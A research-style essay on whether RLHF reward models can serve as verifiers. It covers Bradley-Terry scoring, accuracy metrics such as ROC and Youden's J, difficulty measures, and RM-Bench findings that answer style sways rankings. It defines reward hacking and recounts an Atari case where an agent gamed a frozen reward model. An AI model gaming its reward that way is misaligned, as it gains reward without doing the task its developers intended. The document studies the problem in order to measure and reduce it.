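# Reward models as verifiers: ranking accuracy on harder tasks and its link to reward hacking

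## Reward models and what it means to call one a verifier

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. The language model then trains to write answers that receive high rewards. Researchers call the language model in training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

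RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and is now used alongside other methods. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places it beside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In instruction tuning, a model imitates example answers. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answer to a problem, such as one in mathematics or coding. RLHF is for requests where nobody knows how to write a rule for judging the answer.

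People can't read every answer that a policy writes during training, so a reward model scores the answers instead, and training treats the higher-scoring answer as the better one. This is much less clearly justified on hard tasks, where people themselves struggle to tell a good answer from a bad one, than on easy tasks.

### One prompt and two answers

Suppose a prompt reads, "A shop cuts the price of a coat by 20 percent and later cuts the new price by 10 percent. How large is the total cut?" Answer A works through the calculation and correctly gives 28 percent. Answer B adds the two figures and wrongly gives 30 percent, but its prose is friendly and well organised.

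*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard pipeline, which was used to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers for the language model GPT-3 to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine sampled answers to the same prompt. Every pair of answers in a ranking makes one comparison, so nine answers yield 36. For the coat problem, a contractor should rank A above B. The dataset then holds the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the reason for the choice.

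To make a reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took the language model that had learned from the contractors' examples, removed the layer that turns its internal state into a prediction of the next word, and trained it to output one number instead. The link between those numbers and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

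$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Say A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. Then e² is about 7.39, e¹ is about 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum is 0.73: the reward model predicts that people would choose A 73 percent of the time. A gap of zero means 50 percent, a gap of two 88 percent, a gap of three 95 percent. In other words the gap is the logarithm of the odds.

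Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler mistakenly chose B. When the model already favors the right answer, a mistaken label therefore changes the model more than a correct label does.

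In the last stage the policy answers new prompts, with no human labels attached, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the policy's probability of writing that answer, π_start is the starting model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, for example, and the policy now writes an answer 150 times as often as the starting model did, the penalty is about 0.5, half the gap between A and B.

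The penalty restrains the policy but still allows large changes. For an idealised policy that can take on any distribution over answers, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. With β at 0.1, a one-point lead for A over B multiplies the odds of A against B by about 22,000. Real training stops short of this optimum, but the calculation illustrates how much a wrong ranking can matter, since B would get the same boost if the reward model mistakenly scored it one point above A.

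### What an oracle would supply

A verifier, in the broad sense, is anything that judges whether an answer is correct or acceptable, such as a program, a teacher or a learned model. An oracle is an idealised verifier that is always right. It would reject B outright, and it would reject both answers if both were wrong. It would be right about any text, including text unlike anything a person has written.

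A reward model's score is weaker evidence of correctness, partly because it is relative. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and Ouyang and colleagues had to shift their scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. Each comparison stays within one prompt, so adding a different constant for every prompt would also leave the loss unchanged. A score of 2.0 on the coat problem therefore need not mean the same thing as a score of 2.0 on a research-level proof. Even if every answer to the proof is wrong, one of them still ranks first. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in the training data is likewise often incorrect and only better than the alternatives shown.

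The score also predicts preference, and correctness affects it only to the extent that labelers can see it and care about it. Ouyang and colleagues split the InstructGPT labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models matched 72.4 percent of the choices of labelers in the training groups and 69.6 percent in the group left out, where guessing would match 50 percent. Those are decent figures, given that the labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. But the calculation uses no answer key. If an answer's layout misleads a labeler into preferring it, the dataset records that answer as the better one, and a reward model that reproduces the mistake counts as accurate.

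Reducing preferences to one number also loses information. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's *RLHF Book*, notes that a single score has to cover helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, among other things, and that preferences shift with context and framing. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use the Bradley-Terry model throughout *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* but concede in a footnote that it is not a reasonable assumption once a dataset pools many raters. A later version of the paper explains that pooled preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern that no three scores can reproduce.

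A reward model can instead be trained on correctness. What Lambert calls an outcome reward model learns from answers labeled right or wrong, as the early trained verifiers for school mathematics did. Such a model has the right target but can still learn it imperfectly, and because the labels cover only the final answer, a lucky guess with faulty reasoning counts as correct. Hand-written checkers also make mistakes. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) collected 168 cases where a popular rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed on whether an answer matched the reference answer. Judged against human labels, o3 was right in 94 percent of them. The sample consists only of disagreements, so it gives no overall error rate, but it does show that the rules break down when answers are matrices or piecewise functions rather than plain numbers.

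Unlike an oracle, a reward model makes errors, and these matter most in training. An error does no harm if no policy ever writes the misjudged answer, but training moves a policy towards answers that score well, including any that the reward model overrates.

### A verifier with margin

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, state precisely what it would take for a reward model to be a verifier. A task consists of a set of prompts and, for each prompt x, a set C(x) of correct answers. A reward model r is a verifier with margin δ, for some δ greater than zero, if

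$$r(x, y^+) \ge r(x, y^-) + \delta$$

for every prompt x in the task, every correct answer y⁺ and every incorrect answer y⁻.

The definition is demanding mainly because of the word "every". With δ = 0.5, the scores 2.0 and 1.0 for the coat problem satisfy the inequality, but they cover only one pair of answers. If any wrong answer scores above 1.5, even an essay on percentages that never reaches a number or a string of flattery, the reward model is not a verifier with that margin. The incorrect answers include all finite strings of text outside C(x), so nobody can test them all.

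Razin and colleagues note that a verifier, by definition, has perfect ranking accuracy, meaning that it scores the correct answer higher in every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. But a reward model that orders every pair in a test set correctly may not be a verifier, because it may still overrate an answer outside the set. This is awkward for someone deciding whether to train against a reward model, since they can only check a finite test set but want a property that holds for every answer.

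If the property held, the highest-scoring answer to any prompt that has a correct answer would be correct, so a policy that fully maximized the reward would produce a correct answer. However, the property does not rank correct answers against each other, so the policy might settle on a needlessly long one. It guarantees a cut-off score between correct and incorrect answers for each prompt, but the cut-off can differ between prompts, so a score alone is not enough to tell whether an answer is correct. The definition also assumes a clear line between correct and incorrect answers, which exists in arithmetic but not in tasks like writing a condolence letter.

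### Why checking might be easier than answering

The case for expecting a reward model to do well rests on the generation-verification gap, the extent to which checking an answer is easier than producing it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states as an assumption of its research programme that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour. The paper makes an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer takes about as much knowledge as giving it, unless the user also asks for an explanation.

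Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, uses everyday examples to show how the effort of checking an answer compares with the effort of producing it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Verifying every factual statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. A new diet is easy to propose, but finding out whether it benefits people takes years.

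The size of the gap also depends on what the checker has available. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and good test cases do the same for many programming problems. Without a key, a labeler comparing two answers to a hard question has a much harder job than the sudoku example suggests. Even a large gap doesn't make checking easy in absolute terms. A proof might take years to find and an expert a month to check, which is an enormous gap, but a contractor with ten minutes will still get it wrong.

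From these examples Wei draws what he calls verifier's law: the more readily a task's solutions can be checked, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it, in direct proportion. He names five properties that make a task verifiable:

- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through checking at once;
- the check tracks quality with little noise;
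- the check can rank solutions by how good they are.

His evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI systems have solved most of them. But he also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so few existing benchmarks can test the law. The list is still useful for assessing reward models. A reward model is fast, works at scale and can rank answers on any task, but it cannot create agreement about what is good, and its scores may be noisy on hard tasks.

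Swamy and colleagues use the gap to explain why RLHF works. This needs explaining because the reward model learns only from the comparison data, so using it can only lose information. One could train the policy directly on the comparisons, as direct preference optimisation (DPO) does. The paper proves that both methods lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, if the reward models and policies can express the same set of functions. In practice, using a reward model works better. In the later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a model with 1.4 billion parameters learned to summarise posts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o compared its summaries with human-written ones. With direct training, GPT-4o preferred the model's summaries 49.7 percent of the time, rising to 52.2 percent after a second pass over the data. Training on newly sampled summaries, ranked by a reward model built from the same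 data, achieved 56.1 percent.

Their explanation is that on many tasks the rule that separates good answers from bad is simpler than the skill of writing good ones, and neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data. The reward model stage therefore finds a fairly simple rule, and the reinforcement learning stage has to search only the policies that are best under some simple rule, a much smaller set than all policies. Two results fit this account. First, when the researchers sampled many summaries and kept the one with the highest score, a reward model much smaller than the policy did about as well as one of equal size. Second, when they made writing about as hard as judging, the advantage of training a reward model first shrank or disappeared. It was about one percentage point for two-word summaries, which are barely harder to write than to judge. It was absent when the score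 depended on word overlap with a hidden reference summary, because a perfect judge would have to know the reference text and could copy it out.

The hidden-reference experiment is more informative about hard tasks. Its judge can't recognise the right answer without already knowing it, like a labeler facing a problem beyond their competence, and a learned reward model gave no benefit over direct training in that setting. However, the evidence covers only small models and one kind of task, and the paper claims only that, of the six hypotheses it considers, this one has the least evidence against it.

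The probabilities that a language model assigns to answers can themselves serve as a reward model, though usually a less accurate one than a model with a dedicated output for the score. Swamy and colleagues argue that this is because such a model has to learn something as complex as generating answers. Razin and colleagues prove that it does not have to, and test the point on Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a graph that visit every vertex once. These cycles are quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, can be very slow to find. A language model used as its own reward model told true cycles from false ones in 99.3 percent of test pairs, compared with 98.0 percent for a model with a dedicated score output, yet it could not produce a single correct cycle. Razin and colleagues attribute the usual shortfall in accuracy to reliance on the particular words in an answer. Their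 result still supports the more basic idea that a model can learn to check what it cannot do. But neither model reached the perfect accuracy that the definition of a verifier requires, even on a synthetic task where an exact rule determines every label.

### Reward hacking, outer alignment and three separate claims

Reward hacking means gaining reward without doing the intended task. Leike and colleagues divide it into reward gaming, where the system exploits a flaw in the reward function, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. In their example of gaming, an agent was trained to play an Atari game using a reward model that was no longer being updated. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its true score in the game collapsed.

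Outer alignment concerns whether the training objective matches what the designers want. Leike and colleagues similarly distinguish the alignment of the reward model from the alignment of the policy. If a reward model prefers a worse answer and the policy learns to write answers like it, the fault is in the objective, because the policy learned what it was trained to do. A policy that fails under a sound reward model has a different problem.

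People who worry about reward models on hard tasks often run several claims together. Aggarwal and colleagues, for instance, write in one sentence that reward models which output a bare score, without reasoning first, are prone to reward hacking and less effective on complex reasoning. They offer this as motivation. Their experiments find better results with a reward model that reasons before it judges, which is compatible with the claim but does not single out hacking as the cause. Leike and colleagues accepted in 2018 that some tasks are too hard for unaided people to evaluate, and that is again a different statement from saying that a policy will exploit the errors. There are three claims here, and each needs its own evidence:

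1. **Reward models rank answers less accurately on harder tasks.** This could be true of some kinds of difficulty and false of others, and it could be true without any harm to training, if the errors are scattered and no policy can make use of them.
2. **The loss of accuracy lets the policy gain reward without doing the task.** Falling accuracy and hacking could also occur side by side with a common cause, or a policy could hack a reward model whose average accuracy is high by finding the few answers it badly overrates.
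3. **The result is a failure of outer alignment.** That depends on where the fault lies: in what the designers asked for, in the labels, in what the reward model learned from them, or in the policy's response to a reward that was right.

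## Choosing measures of accuracy and difficulty

Testing whether reward models rank answers less accurately on harder tasks requires a measure of accuracy and a measure of difficulty. A poor choice of either can make accuracy appear to fall with difficulty even if it does not. Some accuracy measures drop on hard problems even when the reward model separates correct answers from wrong ones as well as it does on easy problems. Which problems count as hard often depends on the measure of difficulty.

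### Ranking accuracy

Ranking accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score, so guessing gives 50 percent. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, measured it on problems with checkable answers. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt from one language model, marked them right or wrong with a program, and drew five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. This pairing keeps ranking accuracy from depending directly on the solve rate, the share of a policy's sampled answers to a problem that are correct.

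Accuracy figures from different formats are not comparable. Most tasks in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) ask the reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25 percent. A reward model that orders 80 percent of correct-incorrect pairs properly could score anywhere from 40 percent in this format, if each mistake falls on a different prompt, to 80 percent, if the mistakes are grouped three to a prompt.

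Ranking accuracy also counts every mistake equally, wherever it falls in the range of scores. A reward model that scores 1 percent of wrong answers above every correct answer, and the rest below, has a ranking accuracy of 99 percent. But if it scores 200 wrong answers and a few correct ones to the same problem, there is an 87 percent chance that a wrong answer gets the highest score.

### Verdicts at a cut-off

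A reward model turns into a yes-or-no verifier once someone picks a cut-off and accepts every answer that scores above it. Two rates describe its verdicts:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{correct answers accepted}}{\text{all correct answers}}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) means little without the false-positive rate (FPR), since a verifier that accepts everything has a TPR of 100 percent. Youden's J is TPR − FPR. It runs from −1 to 1 and is zero for a verifier that accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate. Balanced accuracy, (J + 1)/2, gives the same information on a scale from 0 to 1.

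Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend J for choosing between automated judges. They compared two judges on 1,000 examples, 8.3 percent of which violated a safety policy. The first judge caught 76 percent of the violations and wrongly flagged 15 percent of the harmless examples, for a J of 0.61. The second caught 57 percent and wrongly flagged 8 percent, for a J of 0.49. The second judge still gave more correct verdicts overall, 90 percent against 85, because nearly all the examples were harmless. A judge that never flagged anything would have been correct on 92 percent.

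J treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, which is often wrong for a reward model. Collot and colleagues give another example in which judge A catches 25 percent of the positive cases and wrongly flags 2.5 percent of the rest, while judge B catches 20 percent and flags nothing wrongly. J is higher for judge A, at 0.225 against 0.20. J suits their aim of estimating how often models show some behaviour, because the measured difference between two models is J times the true difference. Someone who trains a policy on whatever the judge accepts might well prefer judge B, which accepts nothing wrong. But J also matters for training, since in the simplified model of *Rate or Fate?* (2026) its sign determines whether the policy improves or gets worse.

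Both rates depend on the cut-off. Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and J is the height of the curve above the diagonal at the chosen point. The area under the curve, or AUC, covers all cut-offs at once. As *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines it, AUC is the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, with half credit for ties:

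$$\text{AUC} = P(r^+ > r^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(r^+ = r^-)$$

Within a single problem, the AUC equals ranking accuracy over all correct-incorrect pairs, apart from the treatment of ties. It can be misleading when answers to different problems are pooled. Suppose a reward model gives every answer to an easy problem a score of 1 and every answer to a hard problem a 0. Half the problems are easy, with a solve rate of 80 percent, and half are hard, with a solve rate of 20 percent. Within each problem all the scores tie, so the AUC is 0.5. In the pooled data, the AUC rises to 0.80 because most correct answers belong to easy problems and most wrong answers to hard ones. The increase comes entirely from separating easy problems from hard ones.

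Real data show a milder version of this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined a language model that scores attempted bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues. The AUC was 0.79 pooled across tasks and 0.75 within tasks, because tasks with a higher solve rate also tended to get higher scores. Frick and colleagues reduce the problem by rescaling the scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1. The within-task AUC is the relevant one because a policy in training chooses among answers to a given prompt.

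### How the solve rate changes the value of a verdict

Suppose a verifier accepts 80 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong answers on every problem. A policy writes 1,000 answers to easy problems, where its solve rate is 80 percent, and 1,000 answers to hard problems, where its solve rate is 5 percent.

| | Solve rate 80% | Solve rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 640 of 800 | 40 of 50 |
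| Wrong answers accepted | 20 of 200 | 95 of 950 |
| Accepted answers that are correct | 97% | 30% |
| Verdicts that are right | 82% | 90% |
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.70 |

An accepted answer is almost certainly correct on the easy problems but probably wrong on the hard ones, even though the verifier's discriminative power, measured by J or by its two error rates, is the same on both. Wrong answers outnumber correct ones by 19 to 1 on the hard problems, so the 10 percent of wrong answers that the verifier accepts outnumber the correct answers it accepts. The share of right verdicts is still higher on the hard problems, because the verifier is better at rejecting wrong answers than at accepting correct ones and has more wrong answers to reject.

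The share of accepted answers that are correct is known as precision. It is easiest to follow in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1 - \text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

where p is the solve rate. The verifier multiplies the odds by 8 in both cases. To keep precision at 97 percent on the hard problems with the same TPR, its FPR would have to fall from 10 percent to about 0.13 percent.

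More samples don't solve this. Iyengar derives the chance of submitting a correct answer when one draws N samples and picks at random among those that the verifier accepts:

$$S_N = \text{precision} \times \big(1 - (1-s)^N\big)$$

Here s is the probability that the verifier accepts any one sample. In the hard case s is 13.5 percent, so ten samples give a success rate of 23 percent and a hundred give 30 percent. The success rate cannot exceed precision, even though a hundred samples almost always include a correct answer.

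A drop in precision on hard problems is therefore a reason to trust the reward model's acceptances less, but it is not evidence that the model has become worse at telling good answers from bad. A study of whether accuracy falls with difficulty should use the two error rates or within-problem ranking accuracy, while someone deciding whether to act on a verdict needs precision at the solve rate they face.

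### Best-of-N accuracy and its ceiling

Best-of-N accuracy is the share of problems on which the highest-scoring of N sampled answers is correct. It measures the accuracy a user gets when the reward model selects the final answer, and it is sensitive to wrong answers that get the highest scores, which barely affect ranking accuracy. But it depends on the policy too, because the reward model can pick a correct answer only if the policy has sampled one.

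Best-of-N accuracy cannot exceed coverage, the share of problems on which at least one sample is correct. For a single problem with solve rate p and N independent samples, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose every problem in an easy group has a solve rate of 50 percent and every problem in a hard group has a solve rate of 5 percent. With four samples, coverage is 94 percent in the easy group and 19 percent in the hard group. If best-of-4 accuracy is 70 percent on the easy problems and 14 percent on the hard ones, the reward model chose a correct answer about 75 percent of the time in both groups when one was available. The lower accuracy on hard problems therefore reflects lower coverage rather than a failure of the reward model. Random choice in those cases would have been correct 53 percent of the time on the easy problems and 27 percent on the hard ones,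 so if anything the reward model helped more on the hard problems.

Coverage has to be calculated from each problem's solve rate, not from the average. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solved problems from the competition-mathematics set MATH 27 percent of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give coverage of 96 percent. The actual figure was 61 percent because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. With many more samples, coverage reached 98 percent, but the accuracy of a majority vote among the answers levelled off near 43 percent. The gap shows how much of the remaining failure can come from selecting a wrong answer when a correct one is available, though a majority vote isn't a reward model.

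As N grows, best-of-N accuracy increasingly depends on the few answers with the highest scores, and their quality can vary by task. Iyengar tested the scores from Weaver, a system that combines many imperfect verifiers. Picking the top-scoring answer solved 86 to 93 percent of problems in MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it solved about 43 percent, less than the 46 to 49 percent from accepting or rejecting answers with a single call to an AI judge. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) makes the general point that a sampling method's shortfall depends on the policy's coverage and the verifier's ROC curve together.

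Benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-N results fairly well but training results much less well, so a high score on a general benchmark is weak evidence that a reward model will be good to train against. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and average performance when the reward model was used to pick the best of 16 answers. They then trained policies against 17 reward models. Those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies, and some high-scoring reward models gave poor results when they were built on a different base model from the policy.

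### What "harder" can mean

A task can be harder because the problem is harder to solve, because the two answers are harder to tell apart, or because a person finds an answer harder to judge. A task is often hard in one of these ways but not another. For example, a sudoku is hard to solve, but its solution is easy to judge. The coat problem is easy to solve, but two solutions that both end in 28 percent may be hard to tell apart if one contains a subtle error in an earlier step.

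Researchers measure how hard a problem is to solve by the solve rate of one or more models, or by proxies such as school level. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) compared seven measures on questions ranging from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics. Six concerned difficulty for people: school level, expert rating, the thinking skill required, question length, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh measured how badly smaller language models predicted the answer. Llama-2-70b generally did worse on questions that were harder by any of these measures. But the measures correlated fairly weakly with one another, and Hase and colleagues conclude that they "disagree about which data is hardest".

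Later work with many more models points the same way. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, took the results of thousands of language models and applied item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, with

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

They compared β with human-based measures by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The highest values were 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Neither pattern held elsewhere, with correlations of −0.08 for reasoning steps in MATH and −0.28 for answer length in the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. Length is a crude measure of difficulty for humans, but *RIDE* (2025) used actual difficulty ratings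 of mathematics questions and still found a correlation of only 0.34 with a score based on 35 models.

A reward model that does worse on college questions than on school questions does not necessarily do worse on the questions that a particular policy rarely solves. For someone training a policy, that policy's solve rate is the better measure of difficulty, because it determines how many correct answers the reward model has to find among the wrong ones.

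How hard it is to tell two answers apart depends on the pair. In the benchmark RM-Bench, a pair counts as hard when the style favors the wrong answer. Men, Jin and colleagues (2025) built *Agent-RewardBench*, a benchmark for judging the steps of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as web navigation. They made ten pairs of good and bad responses for each step, had three small models judge every pair in both orders, and kept the pairs on which those models had middling or low accuracy. Selecting pairs that models misjudge is a good way to make a benchmark demanding, but lower accuracy is then partly a result of the selection. The three small models scored 38.5, 44.8 and 49.2 percent on the final benchmark, all below chance. Small models that took no part in the filtering scored 48 to 50 percent, so selection may explain some of the low accuracy but probably not all of it.

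Difficulty in judging affects the yardstick itself. Hase and colleagues list several ways in which a problem can be hard for people: it requires special training, it takes a long time, people remain unsure of their answer, equally expert people disagree, or the only reliable method is slow and costly. On such problems the reference judgement, the more trusted judgement against which one checks the reward model, will contain more mistakes. If the true ranking accuracy is a and a share e of the reference labels are wrong at random, the measured accuracy is

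$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

A reward model that is right on 90 percent of pairs will score 86 percent when 5 percent of the labels are wrong, and 74 percent when 20 percent are wrong. If it learned from people who make the same mistakes as the reference labelers, its measured accuracy will instead be too high. Studies can avoid these errors by using problems with known answers, but that excludes cases that people can't judge reliably, a limit that Hase and colleagues acknowledge in their own work.

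### A measurement protocol

An average over all problems can conceal a weakness on the hard ones. Frick and colleagues trained policies with nine reward models and found that accuracy in a reward model's weaker categories predicted users' later preferences better than its average accuracy did. Nine is a small number, but it is a reason to report results separately by difficulty. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, offer a good model for doing so. They sampled 64 answers per problem from each of 15 language models, sorted problems into four equal groups by average solve rate, and tested verifiers on four correct and four wrong answers from each model where possible. For a reward model meant to train one policy, the steps are:

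1. Fix the policy, sample many answers to each problem, and mark them with the best reference judgement available.
2. Sort the problems into bins by that policy's solve rate.
3. Draw equal numbers of correct and wrong answers from each problem.
4. Report the true-positive and false-positive rates for each bin, with confidence intervals, along with ranking accuracy within problems.

The policy should stay fixed because the same verifier can perform very differently on another model's answers. In Iyengar's experiments, a fixed set of tests passed 1.5 percent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. With reward models, part of the effect comes from the cut-off. At a fixed cut-off, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from the stronger of two models more often, but this pattern vanished when Iyengar set a separate cut-off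 for each answering model that accepted 90 percent of its correct answers. A similar shift between problems could look like a reduced ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so step 4 includes ranking accuracy. The cut-off should also come from separate data, as Collot and colleagues advise, and stay the same across bins.

Balancing correct and wrong answers keeps the test from consisting mostly of correct answers on easy problems and wrong answers on hard ones. Putting the real solve rate back into the odds formula then gives the precision the policy would face.

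The hardest problems often yield no correct answers to balance against the wrong ones. With a solve rate of 1 percent, 64 samples contain no correct answer about half the time. Frick and colleagues discarded most prompts with a solve rate below 10 percent, partly to exclude lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, so their figures largely omit the problems that were hardest for the policy. It is better to keep such problems in a separate bin and report only the false-positive rate, since the reward model will score only wrong answers there for much of training.

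Confidence intervals should account for the similarity between answers to the same problem. For a bin of 50 problems with four correct answers each and a true-positive rate of 80 percent, treating the 200 answers as independent gives a 95 percent interval of about 5.5 points either way. If the verifier accepts or rejects all four answers to each problem together, there are effectively only 50 observations, and the margin is about 11 points. Resampling whole problems rather than single answers accounts for this dependence. Even if all the answers were independent, chance could easily produce a 5-point difference between two bins of this size.

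## Testing whether accuracy falls on harder tasks

Several groups have tested Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model from September 2024, and their results differ widely. *Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 93.1 on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The model scores 70.1 on RM-Bench, a newer benchmark from 2024. Frick and colleagues measured 61 percent accuracy on pairs of correct and incorrect answers from the same language model. Guessing gives 50 percent in each case.

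The scores differ because the benchmarks use different kinds of answer pairs. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *RM-Bench* that earlier benchmarks often paired a better answer from a strong language model with a worse one from a weak model. A reward model can do well on such pairs by recognising how strong models write. This doesn't help when both answers come from the same model, as they mostly do during policy training.

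### Answers that are harder to tell apart

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code, each with a right and a wrong answer. For mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues sampled several answers from GPT-4o and used answer keys and unit tests to pick one right and one wrong answer. For chat, they prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into a correct answer, and annotators confirmed the errors. In each safety pair, one answer refuses the request and the other complies. Refusing is right if the request is harmful, but not if it only sounds alarming.

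GPT-4o's answers are usually long and formatted with headings and bullet points. Liu and colleagues had it produce two more versions of each answer, one without the formatting and one that was only a short summary. Each prompt has three versions of a right answer and three of a wrong one, and pairing them gives nine comparisons. A comparison counts as normal if the two versions share a style, easy if the right answer has the more elaborate style, and hard if the wrong answer does.

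One of their examples is about Schrödinger's cat. The correct one-sentence answer is that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. The wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", but the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the two almost the same score, 4.48 and 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, above that of the correct answer.

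The Skywork reward model ranked 89.0 percent of the easy pairs correctly, 74.7 percent of the normal pairs and 46.6 percent of the hard pairs. All three figures come from the same prompts, so differences in problem difficulty cannot explain the fall. The model made about 8 correct rankings for every mistake on easy pairs, 3 on normal pairs and slightly less than 1 on hard pairs, so each change in style cut the odds of a correct ranking by a factor of about three. The normal pairs show that correctness alone also gave odds of about three to one, so an elaborate style influenced the rankings roughly as much as correctness did.

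For the same reason, the score on easy pairs overstates how well a reward model detects errors. A reward model that scored responses only on style would rank every easy pair correctly and every hard pair wrongly, and its accuracy on normal pairs would be at chance. Accuracy on normal pairs is therefore the best measure of whether a reward model can detect errors.

Which pairs are hard also depends on which style of answer the reward model favors. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, one of the 20 best models on RM-Bench, scored 57.5 on easy pairs, 67.6 on normal pairs and 69.4 on hard pairs. It apparently favors plainer answers, so the difficulty labels are reversed for this model. The other 19 were all less accurate on hard pairs than on normal ones, and 13 of them did worse than guessing on hard pairs.

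Style matters most when the error is hard to spot. The Skywork model was right on only 28.4 percent of hard pairs in mathematics and 30.7 percent in code. Averaged over all three kinds of pair, the top 20 models scored between 79 and 96 percent on safety but only between 50 and 59 percent on code. A bug may sit in a single line of an otherwise identical program, which makes it much harder to notice than the difference between a refusal and dangerous instructions.

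These scores are for reward models from 2024 and do not show how well newer ones perform. The effect of style also appears in a very different kind of data from the same year. Frick and colleagues tested 13 reward models on 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous language models to their own requests. On average, the reward models agreed with 61.0 percent of all the votes, but with only 50.5 percent of those where the user had preferred the shorter answer.

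Some of that fall comes from selecting votes where the shorter answer won. People tend to vote for longer answers, and a simple baseline that favors length agreed with 60 percent of all votes but 6 percent of the selected ones. Any reward model that has learned this preference will look worse on votes that go against it. Similarity between responses had much less effect on agreement with users. On pairs that Frick and colleagues classed as similar, average agreement was 60.5 percent, almost the same as on the full set.

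Evidence that accuracy on hard pairs matters for training is weaker. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models, each trained on a different set of human preferences, with the policies that other researchers had trained against them. The correlation between RM-Bench scores and the policies' performance across several tasks was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. With so few reward models, the higher correlation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.07). Liu and colleagues also used hard pairs for mathematics and safety but normal pairs for code, and choosing pairs this way can make a correlation look stronger than it is.

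### Problems that the policy rarely solves

RM-Bench varies the answers and keeps the problem the same. Li and colleagues varied the problem instead. They sampled ten answers to each question from a small policy, Qwen2.5-3B, and sorted the questions by how many answers were correct. Questions with nine or ten correct answers went into level 1, the easiest, and questions with one or none went into level 5.

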